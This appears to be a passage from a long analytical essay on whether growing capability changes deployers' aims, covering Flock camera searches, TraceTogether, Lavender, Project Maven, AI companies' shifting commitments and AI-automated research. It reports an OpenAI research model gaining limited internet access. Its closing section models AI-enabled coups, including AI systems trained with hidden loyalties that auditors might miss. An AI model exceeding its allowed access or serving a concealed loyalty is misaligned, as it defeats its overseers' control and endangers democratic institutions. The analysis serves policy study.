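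Some of those people were enforcing immigration law. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that local and state officers had run more than 4,000 lookups for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. It found these in search logs obtained from the police in Danville, Illinois, through a public records request. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had no contract with Flock, so its agents asked local police to run searches on their behalf.

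Federal agencies also had direct access to Flock's cameras for a time. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Flock's chief executive, Langley (2025), acknowledged limited pilots with two Department of Homeland Security agencies, including Customs and Border Protection, and said that some of the company's earlier public statements had been inaccurate. Langley told Newsday that the pilots were meant to combat human trafficking and fentanyl, but their parameters were unclear. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* found that border officials regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras and that at least one police department did not realise it was sharing data with them.

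The company paused the federal pilots, but local officers kept searching. In January 2026, Florida's wildlife agency, which works with ICE, ran immigration searches that each covered more than 5,000 networks, according to 404 Media. In Cleveland, where officials had repeatedly told the public this could not happen, the advocacy group IRTF Cleveland counted 163 searches in a month that gave immigration as the reason. In Savannah, Georgia, an ICE agent borrowed the login of his wife, a police officer. An internal audit found 983 searches on her account, and the force fired her, according to IBTimes UK's *Savannah Police Officer Fired for Giving Flock Login to ICE Agent Husband*.

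Immigration officers wanted to find people long before Flock existed, so here too the capability did not create the wish. The federal government wanted this more after President Trump started his enforcement crackdown, and Flock's network made it possible to search cameras in thousands of towns with one query. Most of those towns had not changed their purposes or objectives. The change was mainly in who decides how the cameras are used, because an outside agency with different aims had gained the use of them.

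Chicago is an extreme example because its council never made a decision. The city has no contract with Flock, but its police searched Flock camera data more than 23,000 times between May and July 2026, according to audit logs used in Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago police accessed Flock camera data despite no city contract* (2026). They had access because private camera owners or other police departments shared data with them. No local rules cover those searches.

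### Protests and school places

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes these camera networks, used records requests to collect logs of more than 12 million Flock searches that over 3,900 agencies ran between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests, often giving only the word "protest" as the reason. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, logged at least 38 of these searches. Police in Tempe, Arizona, seem to have searched for any red vehicle on the road around the time of one of the "No Kings" demonstrations against the Trump administration.

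Some of these searches were ordinary police work, such as investigations of threats against protesters or of drivers who had steered into crowds. EFF accepts that others may have concerned real crimes that the officer did not name. But the supplier, Flock, had some part in suggesting that police monitor protests. 404 Media's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* (2026) reports that Flock ran a webinar showing police how they could monitor the No Kings protests and "small parades". This fits the garbage can model, in which people who have a solution look for problems it could solve.

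Flock Safety argues in *Is Flock Mass Surveillance?* (2026) that such uses are rare. It says that 19 of about 3,900 agencies, or 0.48%, ran protest searches, and that a few agencies looking into particular incidents do not amount to mass surveillance. But 19 is EFF's count for the No Kings protests alone. For all protests, EFF counted more than 50 agencies, or at least 1.3%. Flock's argument is stronger if one counts searches, since a few hundred out of 12 million is less than 0.01%.

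We can't tell from either percentage how common the practice is, because the logs contain only what officers chose to type. About 20% of the searches that EFF reviewed had a vague reason such as "investigation", which would be about 2.4 million searches if the share holds for the whole collection. Others had no useful reason. One officer in Indiana searched more than 19,000 cameras and entered "LMAO", and "TBD" appeared in over 6,300 searches, according to IBTimes Australia's *Cops Searched Flock's 19,000-Camera Surveillance Network for Reasons Like 'LMAO' and 'IDK'*. Flock has since replaced the free text with a list of offences, but an officer can still pick an offence that isn't the real reason for the search.

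The clearest new purpose in the logs is checking whether pupils' families live in a school district. Buford City Schools, a Georgia district with about 6,000 pupils, has its own police, who use Flock for these checks. They ran more than 375 such searches between January 2025 and March 2026, according to EFF's *More License Plate Reader Mission Creep* (2026). Residency checks made up over half of their searches in that period, and three-quarters in the first three months of 2026. Some covered more than 5,800 networks across the country. The district defends the practice, saying that it is a sought-after district with a continuing problem of residency fraud.

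Buford matters because the evidence follows one deployer over time, and residency checks account for most of its use of the system. Even so, the district's objective doesn't seem to have changed. It presumably wanted to keep out families from elsewhere before it had any cameras, and sending an officer to sit outside a house costs far more than searching the system.

### Cities that ended or limited the use

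Some cities reversed their decisions to use the cameras. Lynnwood, in Washington State, began using Flock cameras in mid-2025 after its police had assured the council that they would not be used for immigration enforcement. In October, researchers at the University of Washington reported that two sheriff's offices in other states had searched Lynnwood's data in July and given "immigration" as the reason. The police chief shut off outside access within about a week and then paused the whole system, which had run for five months. In February 2026 the council voted unanimously to cancel the contract, according to My Lynnwood News' *Lynnwood City Council cancels Flock camera contract*.

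Others have kept the cameras but narrowed their use. Cleveland extended its contract but began to restrict immigration searches and allowed access only to its own police, according to UA.News' *At least 10 US government and police agencies restrict Flock*. In Missouri, a governor's order now requires officers to state a legitimate purpose and police forces to audit searches monthly and delete most records within 30 days. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) reports that Wyoming lawmakers have considered a three-minute limit on keeping records of plates that match nothing.

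Withdrawals from Flock rose sharply in 2026. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) cites figures from the campaign group Secure Justice showing that 214 cities and counties had dropped Flock between 2021 and late August 2026, 90 of them that August. The group later counted around 300 local and state governments for 2026 alone. Its *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions as well as cancellations, so some of these places may return. In August Flock had more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, so roughly one community in twenty left during the year. Engadget's *Flock cuts over a quarter of its workforce* reports that the company has since announced it will lay off 28% of its staff.

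Cameras sometimes stay in use after a vote to stop using them. Dayton, Minnesota, told the camera company Flock that its programme was on hold and removed its cameras, but later found that at least one was back in service without its permission. In nearby Plymouth, the police chief had staff unplug the cameras after Flock failed to reply for more than a week, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer*.

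In August 2026 Flock also cut the standard storage period from a month to a week, promised to let each city block searches for particular kinds of offence, and made a case code compulsory. The ACLU (2026) called the shorter storage period a possible step forward but doubted the other changes, because officers had easily got round earlier filters by typing something harmless.

### TraceTogether: an old power and a new database

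Singapore's TraceTogether was a phone app, and later also a small token, that used Bluetooth to record which other devices had been nearby. It hardly counts as AI. The government launched it in March 2020 so that health officials could find people who had been close to someone with COVID-19. That June, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the government's technology programme, said the data was purely for contact tracing. By January 2021 nearly 80% of residents had joined, partly because the government had said they would need it to enter public places.

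On 4 January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data. Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, answered that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code let them obtain any data for a criminal investigation. Balakrishnan told parliament the next day that he had not had the code in mind when he gave his assurance. The police had asked for the data once, in a murder case. Balakrishnan later said that a member of the public had raised the point with him in October, so the government had known about the problem for more than two months before it told parliament.

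A month later parliament passed a law to restrict the practice. It limited the data to contact tracing except in seven categories of serious crime, such as terrorism, murder, kidnapping and rape. An official who used the data for anything else could face a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, two years in prison, or both. The law ruled out most police uses but explicitly approved the rest for the first time, so it only partly reversed the practice, although people often describe it as a reversal.

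No new capability caused this change. The app worked the same way in January 2021 as it had in March 2020, and the police relied on a power older than the pandemic. The government had built a record of who met whom for public health purposes, but once it existed, a detective could request it with little effort, much as the police on Bornholm could use a DNA database that the Danish state had already paid for. A technical review of the app would have missed the possibility of police access, but a lawyer who asked which existing powers applied to the data would have found it quickly.

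### Lavender: who counted as a target

The evidence on Lavender differs because it comes from people whom outsiders cannot question. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian outlet, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said Lavender gave almost every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. They said it was trained on data about known militants and then used to find similar features in everyone else.

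Before the war, according to these officers, the military used the term "human target" only for senior militants, whom it might bomb at home even with civilians around. Human analysts vetted each name at length. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, commanders extended the category to members of Hamas's military wing of any rank. Analysts could not vet that many people by hand, so about two weeks into the war the military approved the routine use of Lavender's lists, which until then had only been an aid to analysts. Staff had first checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct.

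The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of them would have been wrongly marked. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said that in the first weeks the military accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant, and on some occasions more than 100 to kill a senior commander.

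The Israeli military denies the central claim, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. According to the military, analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal requirements. Both accounts describe a system that supports analysts, but they differ on how much checking the analysts did, which nobody outside the military can verify.

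According to the officers, commanders responded to the attack by widening the category of targets, and then turned to automation because the new policy needed more names than people could produce. If that order is right, capability did not start the change. But the two decisions were probably not entirely separate. An order to treat every junior militant as a target makes little practical sense for an army that can vet only a few names a day, and these commanders knew they had a faster method. The officers also described constant pressure for more targets, and said that lowering the score at which someone counted as a militant would produce them. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to showing that a capability changed what a deployer wanted, but it also has the weakest evidence.

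### Project Maven: a purpose that grew in the open

In April 2017 Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, set up a team, which became known as Project Maven, to bring AI into military intelligence. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so the team's software would label objects such as vehicles and people. In his memo, Work called this the team's first task, which implied that others would follow.

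Google supplied some of the early technology. When its role became public in March 2018, the company said the work was for non-offensive uses. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. The protesters expected that software that labels objects in video would end up helping to choose what to bomb, and it did, after Google had left. Palantir became a main contractor, and the project grew to combine satellite images, radar and other data on a single screen where staff could also plan strikes.

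In February 2024 an official at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that such software had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Humans still checked its suggestions. By 2025 a pilot project for watching drone footage had become a standard tool for running operations. NATO bought a version that year, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract from 480 million dollars to about 1.3 billion.

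In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of how one army corps used the system in exercises, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that about 20 people could do targeting work comparable to that of a cell of some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A hundredfold saving in staff would make it worthwhile to pursue many targets that commanders could not previously have spared the people for. However, the Defense Department had wanted to find and strike targets faster long before Maven, and it never hid this. Growing capability seems to have determined how quickly Maven's use expanded toward a goal the department had from the beginning. Within the department, Maven is therefore a poor example of function creep in Koops's sense, because officials decided on and paid for each extension. It is a much better example from the perspective of Google's engineers, who had heard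 only about non-offensive uses.

### How far the known cases can be trusted

In three of the four cases, people wanted the result before the system could deliver it, and Lavender is at most a partial exception. Capability may still change what deployers want more often than these cases suggest, because goals that predate a system are easier to document. Old requests, laws and methods provide evidence of them, while there is much less evidence of goals that developed gradually around a new tool.

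The bigger problem is that this section can only include cases that came to light. Flock is prominent partly because its software logs every search, and strong public records laws in many American states let journalists and campaigners study those logs. Singapore's case came out through a question in parliament, Lavender through officers who were willing to talk, and Maven through a leak from inside Google. A force that keeps no logs, or an agency that is exempt from records laws, could change its purposes just as much and never appear here.

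The known cases also leave out deployments whose purpose never changed. News outlets don't usually report that a town's police bought cameras to find stolen cars and still use them for that, and police chiefs don't usually announce that they considered a new use and decided against it. Hidden changes of purpose are missing too, and there is no way to tell which group is larger.

By August 2026 The Washington Post had found more than 50 cases of officers searching licence plate databases without authorisation, often to spy on wives and former partners. These are abuses by individual officers, not new purposes adopted by a police force, but they raise the same problem of detection. The ACLU points out that nobody knows whether Flock's audit tools catch 95% of offenders or 5%. Fifty known cases would imply about 53 in total at a 95% detection rate, and 1,000 at 5%.

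Complete logs would not remove the uncertainty. In Appleton, Wisconsin, a group of residents obtained over 100,000 pages of records showing at least half a million searches of the city's data in an average month. The police had redacted the reasons for the searches. NBC 26's *Group accuses Appleton police of misleading public over Flock data* reports that the group identified at least five searches related to immigration by matching entries against other agencies' logs. The records don't establish that a camera in Appleton matched any of the plates, or that anyone was arrested as a result.

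No published study has followed a representative sample of deployments from approval onward, but two local efforts suggest what one might look like. In one, The Beacon's *More than 2 dozen Kansas City-area cities bought Flock cameras. Here's where* (2026), journalists asked all 77 cities of more than 1,000 people around Kansas City for their contracts with plate-reader companies, whether or not anyone had complained about them. All but three had answered by publication. Forty-two had such a contract, at least 30 had bought from Flock, and four of those had since suspended or ended their contracts. The survey also found a refusal that would otherwise have gone unreported. A police clerk in the small city of Lawson wrote that Flock had approached them and they had "politely said no thank you". The survey covers what cities bought, but contracts do not show what officers later searched for.

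Woodburn's audit, by contrast, follows one deployment from the first camera to the last day and looks at actual use. Officers used Flock in 354 of 1,910 investigations, mostly with success in theft cases, and the police credit it with 16 arrests and nine recovered cars. That is close to what a council would expect from plate readers. However, the audit's authors worked for the department that had run the system, the period was only eight months, and officers had recorded an outcome in just 115 of the 354 investigations. A proper study would do something similar in all 42 contracting cities in the Kansas City area, comparing what each council heard before it voted with a random sample of searches from each later year, and checking those searches against case files instead of the reasons officers typed.

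## Have AI companies changed their own objectives as their models improved?

AI companies have dropped promises about weapons and pausing development, and OpenAI has started selling advertising, which its chief executive once called a last resort. Outsiders can follow these changes more easily than changes in how police use cameras, because companies publish their missions, use policies and safety commitments, and the old versions remain available. But companies publish only what they are willing to state, so what a company gave up is again the better guide to its objective. By that measure, the need for money and pressure from rivals explain most of the loosening at least as well as better models do, but better models are the most direct cause of several decisions to be more careful.

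### OpenAI's mission, year by year

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. A US charity must describe its mission in a public tax return every year, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether the charity still deserves its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's wording for each year from 2016 to 2024.

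| Tax years | Main change | Safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | First version: advance "digital intelligence" and share plans openly | Help the world build safe AI | Yes |
| 2018–2019 | Drops the promise to share plans and capabilities | As before | Yes |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" | As before | Yes |
| 2021 | OpenAI now aims to build general-purpose AI | OpenAI will develop and deploy safe AI itself | Yes |
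| 2022–2023 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" | As before, plus "safely" | Yes |
| 2024 | Shrinks to one sentence: ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" | None | No |

OpenAI's tax return for 2024, made public in November 2025, is the first with no reference to safety. OpenAI did not add the word "safely" until its 2022 return, but the earlier ones mentioned safe AI. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, incorrectly reported that every return before 2024 contained "safely". The headline also overcounts by one, since six wordings make five changes.

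Ebrahim, who studies non-profit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the deletion and argued in The Conversation that OpenAI was now putting profits above the safety of its products. The timing fits this reading. In late 2024 investors provided $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business, and in October 2025 the company agreed on a restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Ebrahim also cites a news report that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team.

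OpenAI says its aim has stayed the same. Its December 2024 post, which Gioino presents as a response to the deletion, appeared almost a year before the return became public and concerns a much earlier rewording. In it, OpenAI (2024) said that it had adopted the shorter mission in 2019, when it set up a for-profit arm, and that the new words served "the same goal—benefiting humanity". After the restructuring, OpenAI again described itself as dedicated to "that same mission".

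If the shorter mission dates from 2019, the 2024 return adopted wording that OpenAI already used, and the deletion was not a new decision made to please that year's investors. But this makes the older returns harder to explain. Sam Altman, the chief executive, signed OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 on 13 November 2024, six weeks before the company published its account. That return still contained both "safely" and "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". On that reading, OpenAI used two versions of its mission for about five years, and it kept telling the tax authority that it did not need a financial return while its for-profit arm was taking money from investors who expected one. The return covers only the non-profit, which had two employees in 2023, but it also states that the related companies are legally bound to pursue the non-profit's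 mission.

The important change in OpenAI's funding came in 2019, when it took on investors because its view of how capability grows had changed. By the company's own account, its founders first thought that progress depended more on ideas from top researchers than on supercomputers. They then concluded that better models would need ever more computing power, and estimated that they would have to raise about $10 billion, far more than the $137 million in cash that donors had given. By 2020, OpenAI needed a product to show investors that its technology could earn revenue.

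Whether OpenAI's objective changed depends on how broadly it is defined. "Benefiting humanity", like a police force's "public safety", can cover many different activities. In more specific terms, OpenAI went from a laboratory with no products to a business with hundreds of millions of users. Its December 2024 post also redefined the mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". An organisation can never complete a mission like that, so it never has to find a new one, as the March of Dimes did after polio.

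Ebrahim's more practical point holds whichever date one accepts. If neither the foundation nor the company mentions safety in its mission, outsiders will find it hard to hold their boards accountable for it. The stronger claim, that profit now ranks above safety, requires examples of OpenAI sacrificing safety for profit, which a tax return doesn't contain.

### Military customers

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the company had replaced these bans with a broader rule against using its service to harm people, which gave developing or using weapons as an example but no longer banned military use in general.

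An OpenAI spokesperson first explained that the company wanted principles that were easy to remember. In a later email, the spokesperson added that it also wanted to pursue some national security work, and named cybersecurity tools it was planning with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. As The Intercept accepted, nothing OpenAI sold at the time could plausibly have killed anyone directly, but a language model could write code or process procurement orders. Some US military staff already appeared to be using ChatGPT for paperwork. A general-purpose model is useful to any large office, including a military one, so greater capability had made the military a valuable customer, which the old rule excluded.

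Google dropped its commitment not to pursue AI for weapons. In 2018, the year its employees protested against Project Maven, it published principles listing AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons. The list also covered technology likely to cause overall harm, with an exception for cases where Google believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. On 4 February 2025 the company removed the list. In *Responsible AI*, Google said it would weigh benefits against risks in each case, which in effect now includes weapons, and stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

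Google's reasons were that AI had grown from a niche research topic into something almost as common as the mobile phone, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should work together on AI that supports national security. Fortune (2025) pointed out another possible influence, that Google's chief executive had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier.

Comparing OpenAI and Google rules out some explanations. OpenAI relaxed its rule a year before Trump returned to office, so the new administration cannot explain why AI companies in general opened up to military work, though it may explain Google's timing. A shortage of capital is a poor explanation for Google's change, because the company had enormous advertising profits. Not every developer gave way under the same pressures. Anthropic refused to drop two of its limits on military use, which led to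 a legal dispute with the Pentagon. The public evidence does not show whether managers at OpenAI and Google wanted defence contracts, sincerely believed that democracies need the technology, or both.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

In May 2024 Altman told an audience at Harvard that combining advertising with AI was "uniquely unsettling" and that ads would be a last resort for OpenAI, according to The Irish Times' *What do ads on ChatGPT tell us about the AI race?* (2026). OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It began testing them in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free and cheapest paid tiers. By August the ads had reached the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

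The evidence that a need for capital drove the change is stronger here than in the other cases. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) cites infrastructure costs as a reason, and the company argues that ads serve its mission by paying for wider access. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) links the decision to internal documents, obtained by the news site The Information, that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026.

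Better models contributed too, by attracting a huge audience that mostly doesn't pay and by making each ad potentially more valuable. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of a conversation, and also uses a person's past chats unless they turn that off. Someone who has spent twenty minutes describing their kitchen to a chatbot has given it far more information for choosing an ad than someone who types "new oven" into a search box. OpenAI also expects that people will soon be able to ask questions about an ad before they buy.

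Altman's preferences may not have changed. A last resort is something a person expects to use if everything else falls short, so his 2024 remark was as much a conditional forecast as a promise. The police chief in the earlier example, who had no plans to search old footage until the price dropped, was in much the same position.

OpenAI's January principles provide a better test of whether its objective is changing. In them, it promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. In the February post, under the same heading of "long-term value", it wrote instead about ads helping people discover products they will love. OpenAI said the earlier principles still applied, so the difference may mean nothing. In March it reported that ads had not affected its measures of trust, but gave no figures. If managers began setting targets for hours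 of use, that would be strong evidence of a new objective, but outsiders probably wouldn't see it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to have matching safeguards in place if a model reached a stated level of dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

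*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) compares the old and new versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. But it moved stronger security measures, such as protecting its models from theft by foreign states, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It now expects to follow those only if other developers do or if it has a clear lead. In return, it promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of nonbinding safety goals. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it was still free to pause development whenever it saw fit, which is weaker than promising to pause.

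Anthropic (2026) said it made the revision because its tests were too ambiguous to convince outsiders that a model was dangerous, US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and no company could achieve some of the higher safeguards alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. A company executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments were futile "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was responding to competition that it expected.

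Anthropic's models were nearing one of the limits in its earlier policy, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to produce a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

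This can be explained charitably, since Anthropic had found its thresholds hard to apply, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the same day as its judgement, without waiting for the threshold to require one. But as Williams and Freund note, the old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Either way, capability was part of the cause, since a weaker model would not have brought the company near the threshold.

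It is less clear that Anthropic's objective changed. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had therefore already said in writing that it might not hold back alone, though in a footnote that many people missed. Williams and Freund had thought the company unlikely to pause anyway, and after their initial dismay they concluded that an honest policy was better than a promise it would not keep. On this evidence, the 2026 revision mostly revealed how Anthropic had ranked its aims for more than a year, although it is a much larger change from the 2023 policy.

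### AI research done by AI

AI companies also use their own models for AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

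These figures measure different things. Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate a share of all its research work, while OpenAI estimated a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to hand over to agents. The success rate will understate progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents fail at. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

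OpenAI planned its change of objective publicly, so a reviewer who had read its announcements would have expected it. In July 2023 it said it wanted to build an automated researcher of roughly human level to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In October 2025 Altman set dates for a broader goal: an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI later said it had met the first target on schedule.

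The plan did widen, however. The 2023 version was about making AI safe, but the tasks OpenAI now measures include much of the ordinary work of building and running stronger models, which someone who supported the original plan could have opposed.

Anthropic's record is more ambiguous. By March 2025 its safety policy had separate thresholds for automating an entry-level researcher's work and for dramatically speeding up AI progress, so it clearly foresaw that models could be used for AI research. But it treated this use as a danger that would call for stronger safeguards, which doesn't show that it planned to pursue it. The July 2026 policy sets a high threshold, which Anthropic will treat as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI research by AI seems to have doubled the pace of progress, fitting two years'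 progress into one. If a normal year multiplies a model's effective scale by nine, a doubled year would multiply it by 81. A model that leads a quarter of the work under supervision could still be far from meeting either condition.

Capability is the most direct cause of the change, because no company can delegate research to a model that can't do it. Competition gives every developer a reason to go faster, but cost is a limit, since OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Similar technology has also produced different results at different companies. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

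None of this requires a new objective. These companies were trying to build more capable AI before their models could help, and automated research is mainly a new way to do that. The more important change may be in who makes the decisions. A researcher who once chose each experiment may now approve a series of experiments that Claude proposed, and the two arrangements look the same from outside the company.

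### When better models made companies more careful

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its ability to hack. Only selected organisations received it, to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

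Anthropic's written policy does not obviously explain this decision. Version 3.0 of the policy had dropped its references to cyber operations in February, as Williams and Freund noted at the time. The company thus loosened its general promises, then two months later restricted one product more tightly than those promises seemed to require. Anyone who judged the company's aims by the policy alone would have missed the restriction.

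The stated reason for the restriction, the model's capability, is convincing because the jump was real and a company normally wants to sell its best model widely. Holding a model back can also bring publicity or save scarce computing power, and outsiders cannot tell how much those considerations mattered. The restriction on models of this strength was temporary. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic still seems to want to sell powerful models, but with a delay and some conditions.

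OpenAI temporarily stopped work that it considered central. It reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August. When the work resumed, OpenAI ran its frontier training without live internet access and could halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

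OpenAI's pause is relevant to Anthropic's argument about pausing alone. OpenAI stopped for eleven days to fix a known fault, without waiting for its rivals to agree. Anthropic's old policy implied a pause of unknown length until it found adequate safeguards, and the company could have lost its place among the leaders in the meantime. OpenAI's example shows that a company can pause briefly for a specific purpose despite competition, but it is much weaker evidence about long pauses.

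That autumn company leaders also asked for limits on the whole industry. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

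Taken at face value, that last remark puts human control above the goal OpenAI has pursued since its founding. The leaders' stated reason is that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe, which would again make capability the cause. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The Next Web reported in October that safety advocates considered an AI bill Anthropic had circulated privately in Congress weaker than the main one already there.

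A company's call for common rules is weak evidence of its objectives, because the company gives up little until the rules exist, and afterwards its rivals face the same restrictions. The calls also fit the reasoning in Anthropic's revised policy, under which a developer should accept strict limits if the others do. A company could therefore make them whether or not its aims have changed. Anthropic could adopt Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait now, without any new law. Doing so while its competitors carried on would mean giving up something it plainly values, but given its own argument about unilateral limits, it seems unlikely to.

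## Could growing capability lead deployers to seek power they had not sought before?

The police forces and companies described so far mostly wanted ordinary things, such as more arrests, more customers or faster research. A head of state or chief executive with far more capable AI might start seeking to rule without needing anyone's consent. Researchers have described a fast route to this, in which one leader seizes power, and a slow one, in which institutions that no longer need people stop serving them. Both arguments start from the fact that power currently depends on many people's cooperation.

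### Why rulers need other people

Suppose a president who has just lost an election orders the army to cancel the result. The president needs soldiers to surround the parliament, officials to keep paying salaries, and engineers to keep the power on. If enough of them refuse, the president has to leave. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the point that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this reliance spreads power through society.

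In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a small part of an army can take over a country without first winning over the rest. Few soldiers want to fight other soldiers, so most join whichever side they expect to win. The plotters capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody objects, the announcement starts to look true, and a tenth of the army may be enough to succeed.

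More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. Plotters also need cooperation after a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because of widespread discontent.

An elected leader can also remove the checks on the office one at a time by filling the courts and the legislature with supporters. Scholars call this an executive coup. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. This route takes longer, and the leader needs a story that supporters can believe in while it happens.

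### What AI would change

Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. If such a system needed no more computation than a human brain, a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. A ruler with that workforce could do without most of the people who might refuse an order. They identify three ways such AI could make a coup more likely.

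The simplest route to a coup is to use AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. An army has to earn and keep its soldiers' allegiance, but a developer could train an AI system to obey a particular leader. Someone plotting a coup would not have to replace every soldier. Davidson suggests that the coup could succeed if 10% of military systems obeyed the plotter and the designers of the other 90% had programmed them to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

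A system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the ministry or army that bought it while working for somebody else. Forethought thinks executives at a leading AI developer are most likely to arrange this. At present they would need a lot of technical work from employees, who would probably notice. If AI did the research instead, fewer people could notice, and outside auditors with weaker AI might not detect the loyalty.

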